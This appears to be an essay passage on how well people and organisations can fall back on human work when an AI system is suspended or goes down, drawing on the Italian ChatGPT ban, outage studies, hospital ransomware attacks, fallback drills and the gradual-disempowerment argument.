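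Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a study of more than 36,000 users. Italy's ChatGPT ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely than usual to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code at the time, and beginners may have lost more time to its mistakes than they saved by using it. *Beyond Code* (2025), however, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

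In any case, these estimates are weak evidence of how well people can fill in for a suspended AI system, because many Italians kept using AI. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which disguise a connection to make it harder to block, rose by about 9% that week. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available, as did rival chatbots. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people can have built their work around it.

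Outages are harder to work around, at least for users with only one supplier. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, looks at people who write automated trading programs for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to about two thirds of its usual level. It was still that low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs kept trading as normal. Losing a model can therefore stop people from building new software without interrupting the software they have already built, unless that software calls the model.

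Investors also trade less when ChatGPT is down. Singapore Management University reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% relative to its average during outages, and *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that trading by retail investors fell by 5.6%. Most trading continued during the outages, and some of the missing trades may only have been delayed.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, worked without them for four days and kept a diary. Participants put tasks off or dropped them, accepted lower standards in their writing, and misjudged how long things would take. Some worked overtime. They were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, although two who did found it more useful than AI. One undergraduate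 said they wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due.

Everyone in that study knew AI would be back on the fifth day, so putting work off made sense. They couldn't have done that in a suspension lasting months, but they would have had time to relearn what they had forgotten and get used to asking colleagues. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Some people who can work without AI would rather not. To measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, paid 57 of them to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. More programmers than before declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks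 where AI wasn't allowed.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the problem, though it believes only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most could surely have done the work without AI. Among the ten who had also taken part in METR's first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. Working without it would mean about 22% more time per task, although the margin of error is wide and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. An employer in a suspension might have enough skilled people and still lose some of them to a rival that could go on using AI.

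### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have a long-established human fallback. When a cyberattack shuts down their computers, staff go back to paper charts, carry test results by hand and telephone one another. They have the skills and usually some practice, but the work takes longer.

Hannah McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, used records from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, to study ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In these attacks, criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by about a fifth in the first week. Of the Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients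 over those years.

When a cyberattack disrupts a hospital, some of the patients it can't take go to other hospitals. After an attack on a San Diego hospital group in May 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments saw 47 confirmed strokes in four weeks, up from 22 in the previous four. The number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. A slower fallback method can also use up another scarce resource. In June 2024, a cyberattack on a London laboratory company slowed the matching of blood to patients. Doctors had to rely more on type O blood, which is safe for most people, and the health service appealed for type O donors because stocks were at risk.

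These attacks were worse than the suspension of a single AI system would normally be, because they came without warning and disabled many systems at once. An authority can give notice and choose which system to suspend. But some patients died even though the hospitals had planned for computer failures in a way that few users of AI have.

### Drills, reserve staff and manual modes

Organisations can keep the fallback working by practising it. In the earlier example, each of the 50 staff could handle cases without AI for one day a month, which would take less than 5% of their time. The drill would also show whether a person can handle 40 cases a day, as assumed. If that figure had dropped to 30, the staff could handle only 1,500 cases a day, and managers would want to know this before a suspension.

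The content of the drill matters too. Casner's pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their judgement, and the programmers with AI help fell furthest behind on debugging. A drill with only easy cases would miss both problems.

Staff also need screens that let them open a case, see the evidence and record a decision without the AI system. A company that removed those screens to simplify its software might have 50 capable people who couldn't do the work. Reserve staff are the most expensive part, since covering the other 8,000 cases would take 200 more people. Several companies could share a reserve to save money, but if they all used the same model, they would all need it on the same day.

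Some evidence suggests that people can keep practicing fallback skills when someone insists on it. Airlines compete fiercely on price but still pay for pilots' regular simulator sessions, because regulators require them of every airline. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The academy still had instructors and textbooks to restart from, both of which it might have lost after a longer gap.

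Outages give customers unplanned practice at working without an AI service, but that practice may decline as services improve, and customers of the most reliable service get the least. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the median number of daily complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a website that collects reports of faults, fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. Over the same period, Claude's outages got worse.

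The objection is that competition makes companies cut whatever they rarely use. Suppose a reserve costs a company $2 million a year, and a suspension has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the company $50 million without the reserve. The company's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it saves money by having no reserve. If its customers would lose another $100 million, the combined expected loss is $3 million a year and the reserve is worth having, but the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

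When a rule applies to every competitor, as it does for airlines, no firm is at a disadvantage for paying to train people. European financial firms must keep exit plans, which is a step toward such a rule, but a firm could comply by naming another AI supplier instead of training people.

Competition can also lead companies to keep human staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna did this because customers wanted to reach a person, but it would also have more people to call on if its AI assistant were suspended.

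### How human alternatives could wither

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such exceptions won't hold. They worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. All three now serve people reasonably well, they argue, partly because they can't run without human work. If AI does that work more cheaply, this protection weakens, and people may eventually be unable to recover their influence.

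Two steps of the argument bear on whether people can take over from a suspended AI system. The first is competitive pressure. A company that insists on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than one that leaves decisions to AI, and could go out of business. The second is "anticipatory disinvestment". Once a task looks likely to be automated, companies have less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, so expecting automation helps bring it about. This can start before AI is any good at the task.

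In the throughput example, the fallback could shrink quickly without any dismissals or any decision to give it up. If 10% of the 50 trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 30 remain after five years, enough to handle 1,200 cases a day. If the AI system's workload has doubled to 20,000 cases a day by then, the remaining staff can cover 6% of it, down from 20% at the start.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Norwegian doctors kept their skill, but the junior programmers learned less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long suspension would interrupt that progress. Companies that had been through one might start training people again, much as the Naval Academy did,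 though only after the damage was done.

If the argument is even partly right, waiting for better evidence of a danger does more harm with AI than it did with drugs. Merck took more than four years to act on the first serious warning about Vioxx, and patients had at least as many other painkillers at the end of that time as at the start. In four years, many of the people who could have taken over from an AI system may have left without anyone being trained to replace them.
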